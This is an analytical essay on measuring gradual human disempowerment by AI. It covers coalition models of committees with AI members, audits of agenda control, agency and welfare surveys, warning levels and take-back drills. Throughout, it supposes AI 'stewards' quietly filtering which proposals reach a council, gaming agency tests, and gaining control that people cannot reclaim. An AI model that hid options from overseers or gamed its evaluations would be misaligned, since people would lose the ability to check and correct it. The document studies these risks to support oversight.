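*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, even for military AI alone. Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, offer one for group decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide.

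A decisive coalition is a group that can settle an outcome by agreeing, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways people can lose agency. An organisation may remove people from a decision (disenfranchisement), give AI systems a part in it (AI enfranchisement), or let AI systems determine which options people see (agenda control).

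A five-member committee that decides by majority vote shows how the measures work. Any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way of picking three members from five. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace human members.

| Members | All human | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
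| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 human, 4 AIs | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 AIs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With three humans and two AIs, the humans can still settle any question on their own, but only if all three agree. Replacing one more human with an AI leaves no all-human coalition that can do this and creates one all-AI coalition that can. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so the loss of human control can be seen only in their composition.

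If the committee instead shrinks from five humans to three, every coalition is still all human, so measuring composition doesn't show the loss. But the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and their size from three members to two. Researchers need all the measures because each can miss a loss that another would detect.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters. A committee of two humans and three AIs could do this by changing its voting rule to require four votes. Each of the five minimal coalitions would then include at least one human. The two humans could block any proposal by voting against it together, but they would need the votes of two AIs to pass one.

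The model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Whether this is a loss of human agency depends as much on who belongs to the coalition as on there being only one. Five humans who decide everything unanimously also form a single minimal coalition, and nobody would call that a loss of human agency.

Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives three reasons people might be unable to leave an end state in which AI is in control: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. By this definition, people can be permanently disempowered even if they are alive and prosperous.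 A count of coalitions can't establish that disempowerment is permanent without separate tests of whether people could take control back.

Researchers also cannot always tell who is really deciding, because a human member may vote as her AI adviser suggests. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) with 50 professional analysts, who used an AI agent to study data and then recommended whether to continue a policy. Four of the analytical choices had two defensible answers, and a coin toss decided which one the agent would favour.

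The analysts went with the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent also had a randomly assigned view on the final recommendation, but this shifted the recommendation by only 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Its leanings on the four earlier choices seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, they predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

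Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both answers were defensible. But counting seats would have shown 50 human decision-makers, even though a coin flip had decided much of the analysis.

### Auditing the agenda

Counting coalitions also misses agenda control. Suppose the town council has five human members, three of whom would vote to end the stewards' contract. The steward that draws up the agenda offers only a five-year or a ten-year renewal, and the council votes 5–0 for five years. All ten minimal coalitions are entirely human, and only humans voted. Boudreaux calls this form of control practically invisible, because people don't know about the options the AI has left out.

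Whoever sets the agenda can determine the result even when every option is put to a vote. For example, one member of a three-person council might prefer option A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the council votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

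An audit can detect much of this by comparing the options that people and machines generated with the options that the council saw. In the town, auditors would first collect every proposal that residents submitted, along with any that the steward drafted and discarded. They would then merge duplicates by hand, so that forty copies of one letter don't count as forty ideas. An invented year might look like this:

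| Subject | Distinct proposals | Shown to the council | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks, roads and other services | 110 | 82 | 75% |
| The stewards and their contract | 12 | 2 | 17% |

The gap is suspicious but not conclusive, because the missing proposals might be illegal or badly written, and human clerks filter proposals too. The auditors could ask a panel of residents, working without stewards, to rate a mix of shown and hidden proposals without knowing which are which. If the panel rates the hidden proposals about the stewards as highly as the ones that reached the council, poor quality doesn't explain the gap.

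To find out whether the filter changed any decisions, the auditors could put a random half of the 38 hidden proposals back on the agenda. If the council passes 8 of those 19, the steward had been keeping out proposals that the council wanted. If it passes none, the filter probably made little difference to that year's results, although the council should still know who wrote its rules.

The audit depends on a complete record of proposals. Auditors can test whether the record is complete by submitting proposals of their own and checking whether they appear in the steward's log. They should also record the order of votes and compare the steward's summaries with the originals, since a council can overlook a proposal on page 90 or reject one that the steward has described unfairly.

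Proposals that nobody made are harder to detect. Residents may never have thought of replacing the stewards, or their own stewards may have talked them out of writing to the council. The panel could write its own list of proposals before seeing anyone else's, but it might overlook the same ideas.

Researchers could already try such an audit in government. The Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group, reports that federal agencies use AI tools to sort and categorise public comments on proposed rules. That isn't evidence that the tools have hidden anything, but many of the comments are publicly available, so an outsider could compare them with the summaries officials receive.

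### Indices and audits in preparation

RAND is working on what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He announced the work in June 2026, and as of early December RAND doesn't appear to have published an audit. He wants to track trends including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles.

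*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a composite measure of how power is distributed among the groups that shape AI, such as technology companies, governments and the public. For each pair of groups, the index would cover one group's resources, its means of influencing the other, which of the other's actions it can affect and how likely it is to succeed. The index would measure only the power of the people and organisations behind algorithms, so it could show a company gaining power over citizens but not an AI system gaining power over the company.

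The proposal by Kim and colleagues covers only the first of ten steps in a standard method for building an index, developing the theory. They recommend that experts from different groups choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys. They don't appear to have published any scores since. Duvenaud has also mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing.

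Snell, Mohamed and colleagues address a narrower question with a pilot index in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*. They rate how well protected 27 countries are against AI making them less democratic, using 29 indicators about AI and 88 about democracy. Denmark scored highest at 86.2 and China lowest at 28.6. The scores describe countries' exposure to a risk, so they don't show how much influence citizens have lost.

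### Whose agency an average hides

The pilot index also shows how an average can conceal a weakness. New Zealand ranks 10th of the 27 countries if Snell and colleagues use the ordinary mean of scores in five areas, but 19th if they use the geometric mean (the fifth root of the scores' product), which penalises imbalance. A country with scores of 80, 80, 80, 80 and 20 has an ordinary mean of 68 and a geometric mean of about 61. A country that scores 65 in every area has a mean of 65 either way, so it ranks below the first country on the ordinary mean but above it on the geometric mean.

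Averaging across people can hide even more. If each of the town's 1,000 residents has one vote on the stewards' contract, and the rules then change so that ten residents have 100 votes each and the other 990 have none, the average is still one vote per resident.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average votes per resident | 1 | 1 |
| Median votes | 1 | 0 |
| Fewest residents who can win a vote | 501 | 6 |
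| Human share of voters | 100% | 100% |

The average can't fall, because the total number of votes is fixed. The human share also stays the same, so a researcher watching only for AI members would report that the residents had kept control. The size of the smallest winning coalition, one of Moon and Boudreaux's measures, shows the change.

Power can become concentrated without changing the voting rules. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that if a few companies and models dominate, they may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. If all 1,000 residents let stewards from one company cast their votes, and the company can set how the stewards vote, its director controls all 1,000 votes, even though each resident still has one on paper.

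If a committee of two humans and three AIs decides by majority, the AIs can win every vote by voting together. If one executive can rewrite the instructions of all three, she controls the committee, which is the kind of outcome predicted in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. If nobody can, the AIs control it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The ten minimal winning coalitions are the same in both cases, so a researcher who reports an AI's seat should also name whoever can change its instructions, or state that nobody can.

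## Keeping the agency figure apart from the welfare figure, and following both

The survey team now has several kinds of evidence about agency in the town, including residents' answers, tests of their stewards, approval logs and records of what reached the council. It also has residents' ratings of their lives. To find out whether comfort and control are diverging, the team needs an agency figure that doesn't rise just because people are comfortable, and it needs to collect both that figure and the welfare figure for years.

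### Removing satisfaction from the agency questions

The team should start by removing every question about how satisfied people are with their freedom. According to Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026), a median of 82% of adults across 138 countries were satisfied in 2025 with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, up from 71% two decades earlier. Over the same period, Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, recorded a steady decline in freedom. More than 90% of people were satisfied in Cambodia, Vietnam, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which all have very low freedom scores, compared with 48% in Greece, which has a high score.

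The mismatch arises partly because Gallup asks about daily life and Freedom House assesses political conditions. People in repressive countries may also be afraid to complain. But satisfaction with freedom was strongly associated with how people felt about their household finances. In the town, where the stewards keep everyone's savings growing, satisfaction with freedom would probably rise for that reason alone.

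For each remaining question, the team can consider whether a resident might give a more favorable answer only because she was happier or less tired. "Are you happy with your say over your savings?" fails this test, while "If you wanted to move your savings next week, could you?" does much better. The coping questions in the scale by D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn, which come from a questionnaire on psychological well-being, also fail. Residents' feelings about losing control still matter, so the team should keep questions about them in the welfare set.

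### Checking the two sets against each other

A careful reading of the questions won't catch all the overlap, so the team also needs a statistical check. It can use factor analysis to test whether a model with one underlying factor fits the answers as well as a model with two. If the one-factor model does, the team may be measuring one thing under two names. Each agency question should also correlate more closely with the other agency questions than with the welfare questions.

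Random error in people's answers lowers correlations, which can make two sets of questions look more distinct than they are. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error. Suppose the agency and welfare scores correlate at 0.6 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The corrected correlation is 0.6 ÷ √0.42, or about 0.93, so the two scores measure almost the same thing.

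An agency scale can pass many statistical tests without being separate from welfare. D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn's Personal Agency Scale had a correlation of 0.49 with life satisfaction in the 2004–06 data they used, slightly higher than its 0.47 with a separate scale of autonomy. They took the links with well-being as support for the scale, because theory predicts them. To show that the scale measured something distinct, they compared it with a personality trait that psychologists also call agency, and found a correlation of only 0.30. That comparison doesn't test whether the scale overlaps with welfare.

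Dropping the coping questions would only partly solve the problem. In the shortest version of the indicators, the three coping questions correlated with life satisfaction at 0.50, but the three questions about feeling in control still correlated with it at 0.41.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on mood

Even when the questions are well worded, answers about welfare and agency can overlap because the same person gives both. People prone to negative feelings typically give lower ratings to both their well-being and their working conditions, according to *Health-relevant personality traits are associated with measures of health, well-being, stress*. A resident with this tendency may likewise underrate both her life and her control over it.

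This effect can be large. Suppose residents' real welfare and real agency are unrelated, but mood accounts for a third of the variation in each score. The two scores will then have a correlation of 0.33, the same as in the care-home studies.

Asking the agency and welfare questions on different days reduces the effect of passing moods, but not of a gloomy temperament. In the American data, people's agency scores correlated at about 0.5 with their life satisfaction in the same round and at 0.37 with their life satisfaction about nine years later. Passing moods may explain some of the difference, although people's lives also changed in between.

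It is better to collect some of the agency evidence without asking residents to rate anything. The team can change a wish and see whether the steward responds, time the withdrawal of a task, and read the contracts. The people who do this shouldn't see the residents' life ratings, because an observer who knows that someone is cheerful may rate her agency higher when the evidence is unclear.

If the agency questionnaire correlates with welfare at 0.45 and the observed measure correlates at 0.10, shared mood is a likely reason for the gap. The team should check that the two agency measures cover the same areas of life, since different coverage could also produce this gap.

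### What a moderate correlation means

Suppose the team does all this and still finds a correlation of 0.4. In a simple linear model, welfare accounts for 16% of the variation in agency, so a resident's life rating is a poor substitute for measuring her agency. As with the care-home studies, the correlation alone doesn't establish what causes what.

The team shouldn't keep deleting questions until the correlation reaches zero. Some of the connection is probably real, and a measure of agency with no connection to people's lives would be suspect. A correlation near zero can also hide two strong effects that cancel out. *Subjective Agency Indicator*, a set of slides from the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), describes both effects. Better-off people may feel more empowered, so an agency score partly counts their prosperity again. They may also become more demanding, and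 so report less agency than poorer people with fewer options. Among the 230 women in the data, those with higher personal incomes tended to score lower on agency in household matters (a correlation of −0.34).

In the slides, OPHI proposes a statistical remedy. A researcher predicts each woman's agency score from circumstances such as her poverty, age and caste, and keeps only the difference between her actual score and the prediction. OPHI warns that a woman might look empowered only because her peers have adapted to having less, and that the calculation may remove a real connection between poverty and agency. In the town, this method could not detect a general decline, because if every resident lost the same amount of control, the predictions would fall too and the differences would stay the same.

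Correlations can mislead in a similar way. If every resident's agency score dropped by three points, its correlation with welfare would not change. And if nearly everyone in the town rates life at 8 or 9, the correlation may be low only because welfare hardly varies.

### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. He stressed that people form these preferences without intending to, unlike a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately tries to want less.

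Elster also distinguished adaptive preference from learning. Someone who lives in a city for a year and decides she prefers the country has learned something, and she will probably still prefer the country if she gets another chance to live in the city. An adaptive preference tends to reverse whenever the available options do. Elster saw a problem in this because a society could satisfy everyone's wishes by first limiting what they wished for.

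Sen applied the same idea to poverty. In one of his examples, a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although Sen saw widows as an especially deprived group. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes a later comparison with the same pattern. Kerala has the highest life expectancy in India and the most reported illness, while Bihar, which has poor medical care and low life expectancy, has the least reported illness.

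In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who spent years carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men earned more and could move up to better jobs, but she accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that governments should guarantee everyone a list of central capabilities, whether or not people ask for them, and let each person decide whether to use them.

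### Respecting people's own judgement

Critics reply that this reasoning makes it too easy to dismiss what people say about their own lives. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who accept bad terms have often judged their situation well. A woman may give her husband the best food because she needs his support and sees no safer way to keep it, not because she believes she deserves less. Khader still thinks outsiders can identify harmful preferences that people would probably give up in better conditions, but she wants outsiders to do this together with the people concerned.

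Disability scholars have had particular reason to object when people's reports of their own welfare are dismissed as adaptation. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and 54.3% of those with serious and persistent disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that explaining such answers as adaptation assumes what it needs to prove, because the only reason for distrusting them is a prior belief that disability makes life worse. The same explanation would let a majority dismiss almost any minority's account of its own life.

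The objection is a good reason not to correct residents' answers merely because a researcher would hate to live with a steward. It is a much weaker reason not to record a loss of options. If a resident can't dismiss her steward, that is a fact about her situation, whether her contentment is wise, resigned or both. The team can count it as a loss of agency without suggesting that she is confused.

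Khader's argument also helps with practical decisions. Ines uses a steward because her bank charges a heavy fee to anyone who doesn't, and that may be a sensible choice. The remedy is to remove the fee rather than to change her mind.

### Testing for adaptation

Adaptation is a claim about how a preference formed, so the team can test it, for example by offering people an option they say they don't want. Suppose 200 residents say they have no wish to manage their own savings. For six months, the bank provides a random 100 of them with a staffed counter and free lessons, and drops its fee. By the end, 35 of the 100 are managing some of their savings, compared with 4 of the other 100. Making the option practical therefore led about 31 in every 100 to take up something they had said they didn't want. If the counter then closes and those people go back to saying they never cared for banking,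 Elster's explanation looks very likely.

Low take-up is harder to interpret. The other 65 may really prefer gardening, or they may have lost the confidence to deal with money. The new option also has to be about as easy to use as the old one, because most people won't cross town for it, even if they value their freedom.

Residents who have lived both with and without a steward are useful witnesses. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. If 70% of residents who once ran their own finances prefer having a steward, compared with 95% of those who never did, some of the second group's preference may come from having nothing to compare it with. The gap may also come from age, since the residents who once ran their own finances are older and could be nostalgic or more set in their ways. To rule out age, the team could ask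 volunteers of all ages to spend three months with a steward and three months without, in random order, and then choose.

Even this isn't conclusive, because people who have just changed their way of life may be reacting to the disruption, and three months is too short to become good at managing money.

### Stories that reveal people's standards

Adaptation can also lower the standard by which people judge their own control. Anchoring vignettes, short stories about imaginary people such as Rosa, help detect this. King and colleagues wrote five vignettes about people who lack clean drinking water. Alison's neighbours are about to elect a candidate who has promised to fix the problem. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks voting is futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could help but have other priorities. Moses can't vote and "suffers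 in silence".

Respondents first rate how much say they themselves have in getting the government to address what interests them, from 1 (none) to 5 (unlimited). They then rate the five characters in random order. The researcher ignores the raw number and looks at where each respondent falls among the characters:

| | Self | Alison | Imelda | Jane | Toshiro | Moses | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
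| **Ana** | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Level with Jane |
| **Ben** | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Level with Moses |

Ana and Ben gave themselves the same score, but Ben sees his position as no better than that of someone with no vote. When King and colleagues used the method in China and Mexico, Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but correcting the scores reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses, who has no vote.

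Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, used vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in authoritarian countries tended to use lower standards when judging how responsive their governments were. A survey in Beijing and Taipei, together with Taiwan's economic history, suggested that fast economic growth, rather than authoritarian rule, was the likely cause.

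If Zhou is right and the effect extends to stewards, then stewards that quickly made everyone richer would raise people's ratings of their own control without giving them any more of it. Vignettes would correct for the lower standard, but not for a wish that has disappeared or for a resident never having heard of a particular doctor.

### Counting people with low agency

Once the team trusts its two sets of measures, it has to combine six or seven areas of life without hiding who is badly off. Sabina Alkire and James Foster set out a way to do this in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011), and the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index uses it. Their method sets a cut-off in each area for how much is enough, and another for how many areas a person must fall short in before she counts as poor or, here, as having low agency.

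In the town, the areas might be food, money, health care, housing, work and local government. A resident falls short in one of the first five if the steward doesn't follow her wishes there, or if she couldn't take the task back within a week. She falls short in local government if a proposal of hers couldn't reach the council. She has low agency if she falls short in at least three of the six. Someone who has gladly handed everything to a steward that follows her wishes, and that she could dismiss tomorrow, doesn't fall short in any of the first five.

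The team sets a separate cut-off for welfare, say a life rating of 7 or more, and puts the two results in one table. It doesn't combine them into a single index, because comfort could then make up for lost control. The figures below are invented.

| | First survey: adequate agency | First survey: low agency | Later survey: adequate agency | Later survey: low agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High welfare** | 720 | 180 | 480 | 440 |
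| **Low welfare** | 40 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The number of residents with high welfare rises from 900 to 920. If these residents rate their lives at 8.8 on average and the others rate theirs at 5.8, the town's mean rises from 8.50 to 8.56. A team that measured only welfare would report a small improvement and miss that the share of residents with high welfare but low agency has grown from 18% to 44%.

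OPHI's slides describe two other common ways of counting, but neither would isolate this change. Counting people who are low in both respects would miss it, because that number stays at 60 in the town. The number who are low in at least one respect rises from 280 to 520, but it would also rise if people with plenty of control became miserable.

The method also measures how much agency people lack. Suppose the 240 residents with low agency in the first survey fall short in an average of 3.6 of the six areas (60%). Multiplying their share of the town (24%) by 60% gives 14.4%. In the later survey, the 500 residents with low agency (50%) fall short in an average of 4.5 areas (75%), which gives 37.5%. This adjusted figure rises when someone who already has low agency loses control of another area, whereas a count of people with low agency would stay the same.

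The cut-offs are judgements, and different ones could change the result. The team should fix them before seeing the data and also publish the figures using cut-offs of two and four areas. If the group grows under all three rules, the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing three areas.

### A baseline and a panel

The first survey should happen before the stewards arrive, and should record what people can do as well as what they decide. Asking people afterward to remember is a poor replacement, because they may judge the past by today's standards. The version of the Ladder of Power that Alkire quotes relies on memory, asking people which step they stand on today and which they stood on ten years ago. If the stewards are already running, the team can still look for comparison to a similar town that hasn't adopted them yet.

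Later surveys should follow the same people, known as a panel. Separate samples would show only that the comfortable group with low agency grew by 260. A panel might show that 30 of the original 180 left the group and 290 others joined. The team could then ask the 30 how they regained control and find out what the 290 had in common.

A panel also removes lasting differences between people. If an optimist always rates her control two points too high, the error disappears when the team subtracts one year's answer from the next. But as OPHI's slides note, a panel can't remove adaptation over time or changes in people's values. If she gradually lowers her standards as her options shrink, her ratings may stay the same, so the team has to repeat the vignettes and the observed tests in every wave.

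One existing panel is the Global Flourishing Study, described in Our World in Data's *Self-reported freedom*. It began in 2023 and surveys the same people, over 200,000 in more than 20 countries, every year for five years. Participants rate from 0 to 10 how far they agree that they have the freedom to pursue what is important to them. The wording doesn't mention satisfaction, but it also doesn't distinguish control from choice. Some participants drop out, and if people with little control are more likely to do so, the average will rise even if nobody's answer changes. A long-running panel also needs to add young adults, or it will contain nobody who grew up with stewards.

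### How many people to ask

The team can interview all 1,000 residents of the town, but in a whole country it would need a sample. Suppose 70% of people have adequate agency and the team wants to notice if this falls to 67%. With a fresh random sample in each wave, the number of people it needs per wave is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of 0.03 four times out of five. The brackets contain the variation in each wave's answers. Because the formula squares the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many people.

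A panel needs fewer people. If 8% of people lose adequate agency between two waves and 5% gain it, the net fall is again three percentage points, but about 1,125 people who answer both times are enough to detect it. The team should recruit more to allow for people dropping out. It also needs a larger sample if it interviews whole neighbourhoods, since neighbours tend to resemble each other.

### Warning levels fixed in advance

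Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments and organisations track the human share of decision-making over time, because in a gradual loss of agency no single change looks catastrophic. If the town's comfortable group with low agency takes nine years to grow from 18% to 44%, it grows by less than three points a year on average. An alarm set to go off only when the figure rises by five points in one year might never go off.

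The team should therefore agree on warning levels before the stewards arrive, and compare each result with the original baseline. The town might decide that at 25% the council must hold a public inquiry, and that at 35% it must stop handing new tasks to stewards until the figure falls. If people set these levels after they have come to rely on the stewards, they may find reasons to accept whatever the figure is by then.

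The rule should also account for uncertainty in the estimate. If the estimate is 24% with a margin of error of three points, the town could already be over the first level. Waiting for statistical proof protects the steward company from a false alarm but makes it more likely that a real problem for residents is missed. Because a public inquiry is cheap, it makes sense to act at the first level when the top of the range passes it.

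Too many warning indicators would make false alarms common. With 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes off in a year when nothing has happened. A few main indicators are enough to trigger action, and the others can help explain the result.

### Preventing gaming

Once a warning level has consequences, somebody has a reason to manipulate the figure. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The English government, for example, told ambulance services to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that some services then recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside the limit.

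A steward company could similarly improve control for residents just below the cut-off and ignore those far below it. The adjusted figure offers some protection because it also reflects how many areas people fall short in. The team should also publish the full distribution, so that readers can see whether residents are bunching just above the cut-off.

The company might also train its stewards to pass the tests. To detect this, the team could publish 20 test wishes, such as eating less meat, and keep 20 equally difficult ones secret. If stewards follow 95% of the published wishes but only 70% of the secret ones, the company has probably improved its test results more than its service. Each secret wish becomes less useful once stewards have seen it, so the team needs to keep adding new ones.

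A company that knows the survey takes place in March can make it easy to dismiss a steward only for that month. Random test dates would help, as would funding that neither the company nor the council can cut after a bad result.

### Drills for taking a task back

Residents may wrongly believe they could manage without their stewards. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it would require them to maintain people's expertise, institutional knowledge and the means of deliberating together. A drill tests this ability directly, as a hospital might practise working on paper in case its computers fail.

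The team could begin with 100 randomly chosen households that agree to do their own shopping for a week. It would record how many got the food they wanted, how long it took and who needed help. Households should receive little notice, because with more warning, a steward could fill the freezer the day before. People who depend on special diets or medicines need a guaranteed backup.

As with the single bank counter, a successful drill with 100 households doesn't show that the whole town could cope. A clinic that can answer 80 calls a day could easily serve 100 households, but if all the residents dismissed their stewards and made 200 calls a day, it could answer only 40% of them. The team also has to run some drills where everyone takes back the same task at once, or at least calculate whether the shops, the bank and the clinic have enough staff.

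The council needs a drill of its own. For one month, its members and human clerks could collect residents' proposals, draw up the agenda and write the summaries without the steward. An auditor would check whether they finished on time, could find the records they needed and understood the stewards' contract well enough to end it.

Drills can annoy people, and a bad week of shopping may lower their life ratings, so the welfare survey should take place at another time. The first attempt is the best evidence of what people could do in an emergency, because they will improve with practice. If 30 of the 100 households manage to feed themselves the first time and 80 do a year later, the drills have increased the town's agency as well as measured it.

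## How much welfare people will give up for control

After the stewards arrived, more of the invented town's residents were comfortable, but fewer had adequate agency. A council member might ask whether this was a good exchange. Part of the evidence is how much of one people will give up for more of the other. Researchers have estimated this trade-off by asking people to compare imaginary lives and by measuring how much money they will give up to make a decision themselves.

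### How the ASCOT weights work

ASCOT, the toolkit behind England's question about control over daily life, has preference weights, which show how much each answer counts relative to the others. *Outcomes of social care for adults* (Netten, Burge and colleagues, 2012) derived the UK weights from two exercises.

One method was best-worst scaling. An interviewer describes the life of an imaginary person who needs care, using one answer from each of the eight areas in the questionnaire. The person might have no control over daily life, for example, but a clean home and adequate food. The respondent picks the best thing about this life, then the worst, then the second best and second worst. If people keep picking "no control" as the worst, even when the list contains other bad things, that answer gets a very low weight.

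These choices show which answers people mind most, but not how bad a whole life would be. The other exercise, time trade-off, measures that. The respondent compares ten years of the imaginary life with a shorter time in which all eight areas are ideal. If she thinks the ten years would be worth seven ideal years, the life scores 0.7. A score of 0 is equivalent to being dead, and some lives score lower.

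The UK weights reflect the best-worst choices of 1,000 members of the public, 126 of whom also did the time trade-off. Shiroiwa, Moriyama and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Japanese utility weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit*, repeated both exercises with 1,050 people in five Japanese cities. They give these formulas for turning a person's eight weights into a score:

UK score = 0.203 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.466

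Japanese score = 0.221 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.496

In the UK, the weights for the top answers in the seven areas other than control add up to 6.215. "No control" adds 0, so someone with no control and everything else ideal scores 0.203 × 6.215 − 0.466, or about 0.80. The table shows the same calculation for each answer about control.

| Control over daily life | UK weight | UK score | Japanese weight | Japanese score |
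|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as I want | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adequate | 0.919 | 0.98 | 0.954 | 0.99 |
| Some, but not enough | 0.541 | 0.91 | 0.089 | 0.80 |
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.78 |

A score of 0.80 means that people would, on average, give up about two years in ten to avoid living without control. In both countries, moving from the best answer to the worst lowers the score more for control than for any other area. The next largest drop in the UK is 0.16, for occupation (how people spend their time).

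Respondents in the UK and Japan differ most in how they rate having some control but not enough. Falling to that level from full control lowers the score by about 0.09 in the UK and 0.20 in Japan, where respondents thought it almost as bad as having none. Shiroiwa and colleagues suggest that this may reflect *pin pin korori*, a Japanese wish for a long, active life and a quick, painless death. Translation could also explain the difference, if the Japanese phrase for "not enough" sounds slightly harsher.

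*What's important when caring for a loved one?* (Trukeschitz, Hajji and colleagues, 2021) reports a best-worst scaling study of 1,001 Austrians for a version of the questionnaire designed for unpaid carers. Before adjustments to match the population, falling from full control to some but not enough removed 57% of the value of control, compared with 46% in the UK and 91% in Japan. Among the top answers for the seven areas, the one for control ranked third, behind those for doing things one values and having space and time to be oneself.

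Respondents in all three countries saw little difference between having as much control as they wanted and having adequate control. In the UK, moving from the first to the second lowers the score by only 0.016. Perhaps people can lose some control before it matters much to them. But a weighted score would then give little warning in the early years of a decline.

Scores near the top of the scale are also less certain than they look, because the researchers made the line pass through 1 for an ideal life. Japanese respondents valued 64 lives by time trade-off and gave the best one an average of 0.746, but the formula gives it about 0.84. A life that lacks only control could therefore have a true score below 0.78.

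### Every index sets a rate of exchange

Adding control and other goods into a single score sets how much of the other goods makes up for a loss of control. Suppose a steward takes away all of a man's control over his daily life, but improves both his food and the state of his home from the third-best of the four answers to the best. With UK weights, the two improvements raise his score by 0.218 and the loss of control lowers it by 0.203, for a net rise of 0.015. With Japanese weights, the net rise is 0.079.

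The English government's published score counts every area equally instead, so the man loses 3 points for control and gains 4 for food and housing. Equal weighting also sets a rate for trading control against welfare, but nobody estimated that rate from people's choices. A geometric mean sets a rate too, although it changes with the scores.

Van Loon and colleagues endorse setting weights through explicit evaluations that draw on a society's values. This is better than hiding a trade-off rate inside an average, but people still disagree about whose values to use. A reader who believes that no amount of good food makes up for losing control can apply that belief only if welfare and control are reported as separate figures.

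Preference weights still help someone with a limited budget choose between, say, better meals and more personal assistants. The researcher can publish the separate figures first and then show how the choice would turn out under several sets of weights.

The weights also mix agency with welfare. None of ASCOT's eight areas is happiness, so respondents may have disliked "no control" partly because they expected it to make them miserable. If a survey's welfare figure already includes that misery, using the full 0.203 as the value of lost agency would count it twice.

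### Independence in the ICECAP-A

The ICECAP-A is a short questionnaire about five capabilities: stability, attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. *Scoring the ICECAP* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) estimated weights for these capabilities from the best-worst choices of 413 British adults. Losing all autonomy lowers the score by 0.18, about the same as losing all enjoyment. Losing all attachment lowers it by 0.25.

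These numbers look close to the UK's 0.20 for control, but the scales differ. Zero means having none of the five capabilities on the ICECAP-A, but being dead on ASCOT. A safer comparison uses shares of the distance between the worst life and the best, which are 18% for autonomy on the ICECAP-A and 17% for control on ASCOT. These shares still depend on how many areas each measure covers. Autonomy's share is slightly below an equal share of five areas (20%), while control's is well above an equal share of eight (12.5%).

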